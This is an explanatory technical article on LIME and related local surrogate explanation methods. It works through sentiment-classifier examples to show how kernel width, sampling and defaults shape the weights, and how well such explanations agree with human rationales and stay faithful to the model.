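# How well local surrogate explanations match human reasoning

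## What local surrogate explanations are and what matching human reasoning means

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one around a single input. A large neural network is too big to read, so to explain one of its answers, people fit a much smaller model, usually a weighted sum, to the network's answers on similar inputs. They then take the weights as the reasons for the answer. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016. Whether its reasons resemble the ones people would give is a separate question, which researchers have tested in several ways that measure different things.

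### One review, two sets of reasons

A sentiment classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into positive and negative. In an invented example, a classifier is given the film review "The film looks great, but the plot is not interesting and the ending drags." It computes a probability of 0.88 for "negative" and 0.12 for "positive", and labels the review negative because that probability is higher. The classifier works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes millions of arithmetic steps to turn them into probabilities. No one can usefully follow those steps, so people call such a model a black box, meaning that they can only put text in and see probabilities come out.

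LIME needs no more than that. It deletes words from the review at random, records how the probability of "negative" moves, and fits a linear model to the results. For the invented review the outcome might look like this, with all other tokens near zero:

| Token | Weight toward "negative" | Underlined by a reader |
|---|---|---|
| drags | +0.24 | yes |
| not | +0.22 | yes |
| but | +0.05 | no |
| interesting | −0.04 | yes |
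| great | −0.12 | no |

Each weight estimates how much the token's presence adds to the probability of "negative". If the base value is 0.50, adding the five weights gives 0.85, close to the classifier's 0.88. The signs depend on the explained class, which is the label whose probability the surrogate approximates. If LIME had explained "positive" instead, every sign in the table would be reversed.

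The last column shows the words a person underlined in the same review as her reasons for calling it negative: "not interesting" and "drags". Such markings are called a human rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets that include human rationales, describes them as snippets that support an output. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives "great movie" as a typical rationale for a favourable review.

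The two columns partly agree. "Drags" and "not" have the largest weights, and the reader underlined both. However, the third-largest weight belongs to "but", which hardly anyone would give as a reason for disliking a film, and "interesting" has a small weight in the opposite direction even though she underlined it. The columns also explain different things, since the reader was explaining why the review is negative, while the weights describe why the classifier's output was high. A classifier can reach the right label in a way no reader would.

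### Where the idea came from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had that last possibility in mind when they introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They were concerned with people who must act on a model's prediction, or decide whether to deploy the model, and who have little to go on except an accuracy figure. Those people usually know something about the subject. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with her medical knowledge to decide whether to accept the prediction.

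"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. But in LIME's explanation of one prediction, the prominent words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The shortcut worked on that dataset, but the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

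The explanation was useful because it differed from what a person would have said. A method that always returned sensible-looking words would have hidden the fault. This fits what Ribeiro and colleagues asked of an explanation. They wanted it to be short and simple enough for its audience, to work with any model, and to have "local fidelity", which means that it corresponds to how the model behaves near the input in question. They did not ask for it to resemble human reasons. People were supposed to judge the explanation against their own knowledge afterwards, and this check only works if the explanation can differ from what they expect.

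LIME spread well beyond those first uses. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) says LIME remains popular because it works with any model and runs faster than an exact computation of SHAP, a rival method that uses game theory to divide credit among words. The paper also notes that LIME's results can change from one run to the next.

### Three meanings of "match"

Most studies that compare explanations with human reasoning test whether the explanation points to the same evidence as a person would. They collect human rationales and measure how far these overlap with the tokens that have large weights. In the invented case, the three tokens with the largest weights toward "negative" include two of the three that the reader underlined. More refined measures use the whole ranking and score higher when the underlined tokens rank above the rest. Both approaches measure agreement only about which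 words matter, and two people who underlined the same words could still disagree about how those words affect one another.

In a more demanding sense of "match", the explanation **combines the evidence as a person would**. A linear surrogate adds up a fixed weight for each word, so in the table "not" contributes 0.22 toward "negative" whether or not "interesting" is still in the sentence. For a reader, "not" has no sentiment of its own and changes the meaning of whatever follows.

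Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured how negators change the sentiment of the words they modify. They showed crowd workers four words or phrases at a time, asked which was the most positive and which the most negative, and used the answers to give each term a score between −1 and 1. Putting a negator such as "not" before a positive word lowered its score by 0.926 on average, and putting one before a negative word raised it by 0.791. Negation does not simply flip the sign of a word's score, since "did not harm" scored only 0.194. LIME can give "not" a different weight in each review it explains, but only one weight within a review.

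Testing this sense of "match" requires human ratings of phrases, because underlined words carry too little information. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews in which people have scored the phrases as well as the whole sentences. For each explanation method, they computed the correlation between the human scores and the method's importance scores for the phrases. On a classifier built from the language model BERT, an additive method called GradSHAP reached a correlation of 0.60, while their own best method, which scores a phrase as a unit, reached 0.66. They did not test LIME. The additive method did worse, as expected, but the gap is smaller than the "not interesting" example would suggest, perhaps because many phrases contain nothing that reverses or cancels anything. The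 two methods also differ in more than additivity.

An explanation can also be judged by whether it **lets a person predict the model's behaviour**, with much less concern for whether it resembles human reasoning. The technical term is simulatability. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they ran two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's outputs on other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual test for explanations of large language models.

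An explanation can help people predict a classifier's output without citing the evidence they would cite themselves, as an item from Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test illustrates. The classifier labeled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" *positive*, though most readers would presumably call it negative and underline "sucks". LIME, explaining the positive class, gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23, while "funny", "moment" and the base value summed to 1.04. Participants then had to predict the output for a garbled variant, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The weights suggest that the prediction should stay positive, because the variant keeps the positive words and replaces the one important negative word with a near-synonym, and it did stay positive. Before seeing explanations, 3 of 6 responses were correct, and afterwards 5 of 6 were, counting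 responses for LIME together with those for one other method. Six responses are too few to establish that the explanations helped, but the item shows how weights that look wrong as reasons for the review's sentiment can be what someone needs to predict a classifier that has got the review wrong.

### Faithfulness and agreement

The two main terms in this literature are **agreement**, the measured overlap between an explanation and human rationales, and **faithfulness**, how accurately an explanation describes what the model used to reach its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". High agreement does not imply high faithfulness, or the reverse.

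An image classifier from the original LIME paper shows this clearly because its builders knew how it made its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

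Suppose this classifier correctly labels a photograph of a wolf in snow, and a person marks the wolf's muzzle and ears as the reason for the label. A faithful explanation of the classifier's label would highlight the snow and have no agreement with the person's markings. Scoring explanations against those markings would therefore favor a false explanation that highlights the muzzle and ears, because it matches them perfectly.

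Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is merely convincing but the judge takes it for the model's real grounds, the result may be worse than having no explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. On this view, human judgement of an explanation measures only how convincing it is. DeYoung and colleagues likewise accept that overlap with human rationales on their benchmark does not establish that the model relied on those words.

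Many papers call agreement "plausibility", which causes some confusion because the word has a second use. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), plausibility means being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. An explanation can convince a reader without picking the words she would have picked. She might accept "but" as a good clue once an explanation highlights it, though she would not have underlined it herself. "Agreement" is the safer word for a score computed from markings that people made without seeing the explanation.

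Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for a high score. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues against doing so and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Resck and colleagues do pursue plausibility, but by changing the classifier. They train it partly on the passages that people marked, hoping that it will come to depend on those passages and that faithful explanations will then show this dependence. They avoid training on the explanations themselves because they do not want to teach the model to manipulate the explainer. The objection applies much less to this approach, provided that the explanations are faithful to the retrained model.

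That proviso is hard to check. In the wolf example, the builders knew what the classifier used because they had rigged the training photographs. Nobody knows this about an ordinary model, so researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Published results for LIME's agreement differ widely, even though agreement seems the easier quantity to measure, since it needs only the weights, the markings and a formula. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, report agreement as high as 0.9685 out of a maximum of 1. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, report 0.336 and 0.255 on a different measure, on which random weights would score about 0.5.

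## Building a surrogate for one prediction

Some of that spread may arise before anyone compares an explanation with a person's markings. LIME has many settings, and changing them can change the weights for the same prediction, sometimes reversing their signs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method in this family rests on assumptions, and that a study should report them alongside its weights. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

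A three-word review is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not good film", and its probability for "positive" depends on the words present as follows:

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 |
| "good" without "not" | 0.9 |
| "not" without "good" | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 |

"Film" has no effect. On its own, "good" raises the probability by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. After "not", it lowers the probability by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. A linear surrogate has only one weight for "good", so it can't represent both effects.

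### Choosing units and deleting some of them

LIME builds its explanations from units that it can remove and that a person can understand. These units can differ from the classifier's inputs. A neural network may represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers, but a weight on one of those numbers would mean nothing to a reader, so the explanation uses whole words. The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches of the picture cannot reveal that rule, because the sepia tone is in every patch.

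The official software package, lime, splits text at any character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t", and the negation is divided between two units. By default, the package also treats all occurrences of a word as one unit and deletes them together. This leaves fewer weights to estimate and suits classifiers that only count words. The documentation recommends a separate unit for each occurrence if the classifier uses word order, as current neural networks do. Separate units are also closer to how people mark a text, since a reader may underline one "not" and ignore another.

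A mask marks each unit as kept (1) or deleted (0). For "not good film", the mask 0, 1, 0 keeps only "good". Three words have eight possible masks, but thirty words have more than a billion, so LIME draws a random sample. The package picks how many words to delete, with every number from one to the full length equally likely, and then deletes that many at random. The average copy loses slightly more than half its words. The simpler method of tossing a coin for each word would delete close to half the words in nearly every copy of a long text, so hardly any copies would resemble the original.

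The next choice is what, if anything, to put in place of a removed word. Deleting the word is simple but produces unnatural texts such as "not film". A placeholder keeps the remaining words in their positions, and the lime package inserts one when it treats each word position as a separate unit. The ferret library, which runs several explanation methods on text classifiers, masks tokens by default when it runs LIME. Using a placeholder is sensible if the classifier's training data included the same placeholder, but doubtful otherwise.

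### Querying the model

LIME passes each altered copy to the classifier and records one number, normally the probability of the explained class. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a guide to building custom surrogates, points out that one could instead record the predicted label and fit a classifier to the labels. This is the only option when a system returns no probabilities, but it loses any change in probability that is too small to change the label. For example, deleting "good" from "not good film" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.3, but the label stays negative, so the labels used to fit the surrogate would not reflect the change.

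Some researchers fit the surrogate to the raw score the model computes before converting it to a probability. This helps when the classifier is very confident, because removing one word barely changes a probability of 0.999 but may change the raw score considerably. However, it requires access to the raw scores, and the surrogate's weights are then in units that mean little to most readers.

When there are two classes, switching the explained class reverses the signs of LIME's weights. This follows from the linearity of LIME's weights in the model. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) showed that the weights for a sum of two models are the sums of their weights. The probability of "negative" is 1 minus the probability of "positive", and the constant 1 affects only the base value. With three or more classes, the signs don't simply reverse, and the weights for one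 class may give little information about the weights for another.

Querying the model accounts for most of the running time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

### Weighting copies by proximity

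The surrogate is supposed to describe the model near the original input, so LIME gives similar copies more influence on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original input, z is an altered copy, D is the distance between them and σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to the original has distance 0 and weight 1. As the distance grows, the weight falls toward 0, and it falls faster when σ is small.

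For text, D is usually the cosine distance between the two masks, which equals 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept. The weight therefore depends only on how many words are missing, as Mardaoui and Garreau note. Deleting "not" counts as much as deleting "film", although a reader would hardly consider the two changes equal. At the package's default width, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words keeps 98% of the full weight, one that has lost half keeps 50%, and one that has lost nine-tenths keeps about 2%. The default neighbourhood is therefore rather wide, and reviews with half their words missing noticeably affect the result.

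A narrow kernel keeps the fit close to the original, where a linear model is more likely to be accurate, but few copies then carry much weight, so the estimates are noisier. A wide kernel uses more of the sample but averages over texts that have little in common with the one being explained. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their documents, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, on a scale where the default is 0.25.

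They also proved that the weights settle to fixed values as the number of copies grows, but their guarantee is too loose to be useful for choosing how many copies to use. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default width it includes a factor of e¹⁶⁰.

### Fitting the linear model

LIME then looks for the simple model that best reproduces the recorded outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as

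ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

- f is the model to be explained, and f(z) is its output on the altered copy z.
- g is a candidate surrogate, and G is the set of candidates, here all linear models.
- L measures how badly g reproduces f near x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as using too many words.
- ξ(x) is the explanation, meaning the surrogate with the lowest total.

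For a linear surrogate, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the sampled copies, and z′ is the mask that produced the copy z. The surrogate's input is only the zeros and ones in the mask, whereas the classifier's is the text itself. Minimising L is a weighted least squares problem.

G could contain other kinds of model. Sokol and colleagues favour a linear model if the user wants a weight for each unit and the units are reasonably independent, and suggest a decision tree for users who want logical conditions. A tree that first checks for "not" and then for "good" would reproduce all four outputs of the example classifier exactly. On a longer text, though, a tree that captured every such combination would quickly become too large to read.

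With a linear surrogate, the result for "not good film" depends on the kernel width. Suppose first that the kernel is so wide that all eight masks count equally. Each word is then present in half the copies, independently of the others, and its least-squares weight is simply the average change that its presence makes:

- "not" changes the output by 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 when "good" is present and by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 when it is absent, so its weight is −0.5.
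- "good" changes the output by 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 when "not" is present and by 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 when it is absent, so its weight is +0.1.
- "film" changes nothing, so its weight is 0.

The model's average output is 0.45, which puts the base value at 0.65. For the full review, the surrogate gives 0.65 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.25, while the model gives 0.1, an error of 0.15. The error is the same size for the other three combinations of "not" and "good", so the squared errors add up to 0.09. The squared deviations of the model's outputs from their average add up to 0.35. R squared, the share of the variation that the surrogate reproduces, is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.35, or about 0.74.

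Now suppose the kernel is so narrow that only the original and the three copies with a single deletion count. The model outputs 0.9 for "good film", 0.3 for "not film" and 0.1 for "not good". Deleting "not" raises the output by 0.8, so "not" gets a weight of −0.8. Deleting "good" raises it by 0.2, so "good" gets −0.2, and "film" again gets 0. The base value is 1.1.

| Words present | Model | Surrogate, all masks equal | Surrogate, original and single deletions |
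|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| "good" without "not" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| "not" without "good" | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.1 |

Changing the kernel width changed the sign of the weight on "good", and both answers are correct. Averaged over all the texts that these words can form, "good" pushes the classifier toward "positive". In this review it pushes toward "negative", because the classifier is more confident that "not good film" is negative than that "not film" is. The second answer seems closer to what people usually want to know about a single prediction, but its surrogate is unreliable for texts less similar to the review. It gives a probability of 1.1 for a text with neither "not" nor "good".

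The narrow fit is perfect on the four copies it uses, but that is easy to achieve with four numbers to adjust and four outputs to match. The documentation of eli5, another package that implements LIME, warns that when a score is high, the similarity measure may have given most copies such low weights that the remaining area is "too small to be interesting".

### Keeping only K words

A review of 200 words would get up to 200 weights, too many to read easily. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore allow at most K words with non-zero weights, by setting Ω(g) to infinity for any surrogate that uses more. Finding the best K words exactly is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten words from a hundred. They instead use Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. As the penalty increases, one weight after another shrinks to exactly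 zero, and LIME stops when K words are left. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, so LIME then refits the weights of those K words by least squares.

The official package offers Lasso but doesn't use it by default. If K is six or less, the package adds words one at a time, each time choosing the word that most improves the fit. For larger K, it fits all the words once and keeps those with the largest absolute weights, which is much faster. A five-word explanation can therefore differ from the first five words of a ten-word explanation.

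A small K makes an explanation readable, but it can drop a word that matters to a reader because the word adds little to the fit. With K = 1 and all masks weighted equally, the surrogate for "not good film" keeps only "not", and R squared falls just from 0.74 to 0.71. Sokol and colleagues recommend dropping units for tabular data but consider it harmful for text and images, because it leaves gaps in the sentence or picture. Comparing weights with human rationales is another reason to keep every word, since discarded words all get zero weight and cannot be ranked against each other.

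### Images and tabular data

For images, the units are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches that a mask removes. The lime package instead fills each patch with its own average colour, unless the user picks a colour. An average fill is less jarring, but it hardly changes a patch that was already nearly uniform. A patch of plain snow would stay white, so this default could understate how much the wolf classifier depends on snow. A fixed grey would show the dependence more clearly, but it adds grey shapes that the classifier may never have seen.

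Tabular data has no obvious equivalent of deletion, because a patient always has some age. LIME instead divides each numerical column into ranges, by default at the quartiles of the training data. A one in the mask means the altered copy's value falls in the same range as the original's, and a zero means it falls in another. In an example from Sokol and colleagues, a feature has the value 4 and its range runs from 2 to 7, so the weight estimates how being inside that range rather than outside it affects the prediction. The model needs a specific number as input, so LIME draws one at random from the chosen range, which adds another source of variation between runs.

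### What the official software does by default

Many users never change the settings, so the defaults decide what many published explanations mean. The documentation of lime lists these:

| Setting | Text | Images | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained class | class number 1 | the five most probable classes | class number 1 |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
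| Maximum units in the explanation | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |

The package counts classes from zero, so class 1 is the second in the classifier's list. If the list is "negative, positive", the text explainer explains "positive" by default, even when the classifier predicts "negative". A user who takes the highest weights as the reasons for that prediction will then mistake evidence against it for evidence in its favor. Setting the option "top_labels" to 1 makes the package explain the predicted class. The LIME function in ferret also explains class 1 by default.

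The text width of 25 is equivalent to the image width of 0.25, because the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100. The code's kernel takes the square root of the exponential in the published formula, so a width of 25 in the code corresponds to a σ of about 35 in the formula on the same scale. The code fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large weights. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this penalty is negligible with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words.

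Sampling has a larger effect. Every random copy loses at least one word, so the original text appears only once among the 5,000. For "not good film", the default settings give weights of about −0.55 for "not", +0.05 for "good" and +0.1 for "film". The classifier ignores "film", yet "film" gets twice the weight of "good". This happens because the copy "not good" appears more than 500 times with an output of 0.1, while "not good film" appears only once, so the fit associates the absence of "film" with a low output. Three words are an extreme case, and the effect should shrink in longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau analysed the default method, except for the selection of K words, and proved that it gives large weights to the words that decide the output of simple decision trees.

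### KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which fits the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME but replaces LIME's adjustable kernel with a fixed one. With this kernel, the fitted weights are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A word's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time, starting from none.

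In the running example, "not" changes the output by −0.2 if it is added before "good" and by −0.8 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.5. "Good" changes the output by +0.4 if it is added before "not" and by −0.2 if it is added after, so its value is +0.1. "Film" gets exactly 0. LIME gave the same weights when all masks were weighted equally, because both methods split an interaction between two words evenly. When three or more words interact, the results generally differ.

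For an input of M units, a mask that keeps k of them has the weight

π(k) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k units. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the empty text and on the original. For "not good film" the base value becomes 0.5, and the surrogate gives 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, as the model does. The error moves to the partial copies, so that "good" without "not" now gets 0.6 where the model gives 0.9.

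Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's kernel, loss and penalty are chosen heuristically. They show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The base value and the weights must add up to the model's output. A unit missing from the original input must get no weight. If the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its weight must not fall. The choice of kernel matters in practice. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel divide non-linear effects among the inputs quite differently. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes more generally that when an additive model is fitted by weighted least squares, different kernels give different coefficients, and the Shapley kernel is chosen to give Shapley values.

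With KernelSHAP, the user thus doesn't have to choose a width, and the weights always sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. But its kernel isn't local in LIME's sense. In a text of 15 words, a copy with one word left has the same weight as a copy with one word missing, and each counts about 1,700 times as much as a copy with seven words left. A single word is an unusual input for a review classifier, yet the classifier's output for it has a large influence on the result. KernelSHAP also has no complexity penalty, so it gives a weight to every unit.

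### Anchors

Anchors, a 2018 method from the inventors of LIME, replaces the weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of words that, when kept, should leave the model's label unchanged on nearly all altered copies, typically at least 95%. The method starts with an empty rule, adds words and tests each candidate on fresh copies. Among the rules that pass, it selects the one that applies to the most inputs.

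For "not good film", the rule is "if 'not' is present, the label is negative". Every copy that keeps "not" has a probability of 0.1 or 0.3 for "positive", so the label is always negative. "Good" would fail as an anchor, because copies that keep it are negative with "not" and positive without it. The rule avoids the problem of the changing sign because it assigns no number to "good".

A rule also shows where it applies, whereas a list of weights doesn't show how far from the original text it still holds. But an anchor doesn't rank its words or include evidence against the prediction. If the model is close to switching labels, the rule may need most of the text before it is reliable, and then it explains very little.

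## Checking that the surrogate describes the model

A surrogate's weights and rules are worth comparing with human reasons only if the surrogate approximates the model well. A bad approximation can match or miss a person's markings by chance. If a reader underlines six words of a thirty-word review, five words picked at random will include one of hers on average, and about a quarter of such lists will include two or more.

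Systematic errors are worse, because averaging over many inputs doesn't remove them. In the wolf example, filling the removed patches with their average colour can hide the classifier's dependence on snow. Patches that show the animal may then move up the ranking, which raises agreement with people even though the explanation is worse. Errors can also lower agreement, because a surrogate that fits a sensible classifier badly may have weights that look arbitrary. A researcher who hasn't checked the fit could then wrongly blame the classifier.

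### Local fit

The lime package returns an R squared with each explanation. It measures how well the surrogate fits the model's predictions on altered copies of the input, with copies closer to the original counting more. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that some models are so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful. They proposed estimating the fit and showing it to the user.

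Surrogates sometimes fit the model only moderately well. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. The median R squared was 0.545, so the typical explanation left nearly half of the variation in the forest's predictions unaccounted for, although it gave a weight to all twelve features. About a fifth of the explanations had an R squared below 0.5.

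A low R squared is a clear warning, but a high one is weaker evidence that the surrogate describes the model, because a surrogate with 200 weights can fit a few hundred copies closely and still fail on the next few hundred. It is safer to compute the score on fresh copies. R squared also depends on how much the model's output varies. If a confident classifier's output stays between 0.97 and 0.99 whichever words LIME removes, a surrogate with an R squared of 0.3 is still typically wrong by less than 0.01. The average error in probability is therefore worth reporting too, as is the difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs on the unaltered input.

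Interactions between words are a common cause of poor fit, because a single weight per word has to average over them. The formulas that Mardaoui and Garreau derived for text show how much this can hide. Take a classifier that outputs 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. With a wide kernel and a long text, each of those words gets a weight of roughly

6 / [(p + 1)(p + 2)]

while the other words get weights near zero. The weight is 1 if the classifier needs only one word, 0.5 if it needs two, 0.3 if it needs three and 0.14 if it needs five. Yet deleting any one of the five words from the original text takes the output from 1 to 0. The weights are small because a random copy rarely keeps all five words, so in most copies the output is 0 whether or not a given word is there.

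This can distort a comparison with people. Suppose five words of a phrase together add 0.8 to the output, and a single word elsewhere adds 0.2. The surrogate gives each word of the phrase a weight of about 0.11, so the single word ranks first. A person who underlined the phrase would seem to disagree with the model, even though the model's output depends mostly on it.

One remedy is to use a nonlinear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which replaces the linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines. These are sums of terms such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to a threshold t and rises linearly after it. Products of such terms can represent interactions. HF-LIME also samples from a ball around the input, with distances that follow the kernel, so it needs no proximity weights.

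Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five tabular datasets with three types of classifier and six kernel widths. They measured the error of each surrogate on 50,000 fresh samples near the input. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON is an earlier method that uses the same ball sampling with a linear surrogate, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling. LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in 2 of the 90 combinations that Shrestha and colleagues list, although they write that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout.

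Some of LIME's errors in this test were large. At the default width, its error for a neural network on the breast cancer data was 0.985. This is worse than always guessing a probability of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5. LIME had probably fitted the surrogate to samples too unlike those in the test.

HF-LIME would help less with text. A word is either present or absent, and a curve through two points fits no better than a straight line, so only the products of features could improve the fit. HF-LIME also adds up the terms involving each feature into a single number, which no longer shows the interactions that improved the fit.

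### Repeated runs

Repeating the explanation ten or twenty times with different random seeds (the starting values of the random number generator) shows how much random sampling changes the weights. If the explanation is unstable, words enter and leave the list or weights change sign between runs.

A common measure of stability is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of distinct words across the two lists. Two five-word lists with four words in common have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. With three words in common, the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

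In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest that classifies breast tumours. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the input and selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently. The researchers then developed S-LIME, which keeps adding copies until the selection is stable. They compared the two methods over 20 runs each, on the tumour data and on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 patient measurements over 24 hours). The table gives the average Jaccard index for one tumour and one patient.

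| Features in the list | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

For the tumour, LIME always found the same top two features but often swapped their order, so the index is lower for the top feature alone than for the top two. On the sepsis network, even the top feature usually differed from run to run.

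S-LIME works within Lasso, which adds features one at a time and always takes the one most correlated with the error that remains. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME tests whether its lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would produce. If not, S-LIME estimates how many copies it needs from

n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²

where n is the current number of copies, z_α is the lead that the test requires, in standard errors, and z_p is the lead it found. If the test requires 1.645 and the lead is 0.8, S-LIME needs about 4.2 times as many copies. Two features that matter equally would keep it running forever, so the user sets an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 copies for the tumour data and 100,000 for sepsis.

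Zhou and colleagues point out that using more copies removes only the variation due to sampling. The result still depends on the kernel width and on the particular model. They also caution that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit the sepsis network at all, even if its list of features is stable. A stable explanation can still be misleading. In the three-word review "not good film", for instance, extra copies would not remove the weight that the default settings give to the irrelevant "film".

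The proximity weights can cause instability. Ribeiro and colleagues expected these weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that they make it less stable when the kernel is narrow. They explained a neural network's predictions for 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches across seeds. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies per photograph. LIME became more stable when they removed the proximity weights.

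Their explanation is that the altered copies get very small weights. In their version of LIME, a copy with m missing patches gets the weight exp(−m/σ²). At σ = 0.25, this is about 10⁻⁷ for one missing patch and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for ten. In a photograph with 20 patches, only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one patch missing. Almost no copy therefore influences the fit, and the small penalty on large surrogate weights dominates it. The penalty pushes all the surrogate's weights toward zero, and R squared falls to nearly zero.

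This collapse depends on the distance measure. With the official package's cosine distance, a copy missing half its patches keeps about half the full weight at the same kernel width. The result is therefore a reason for caution about narrow kernels, but it does not show that all LIME explanations at the default setting are empty.

Tan and colleagues propose GLIME, a family of methods that build proximity into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial draws copies close to the original more often and counts all copies equally. It converges to the same weights as LIME but needs far fewer copies. It keeps LIME's linear surrogate and way of filling removed patches, and it still needs a kernel width.

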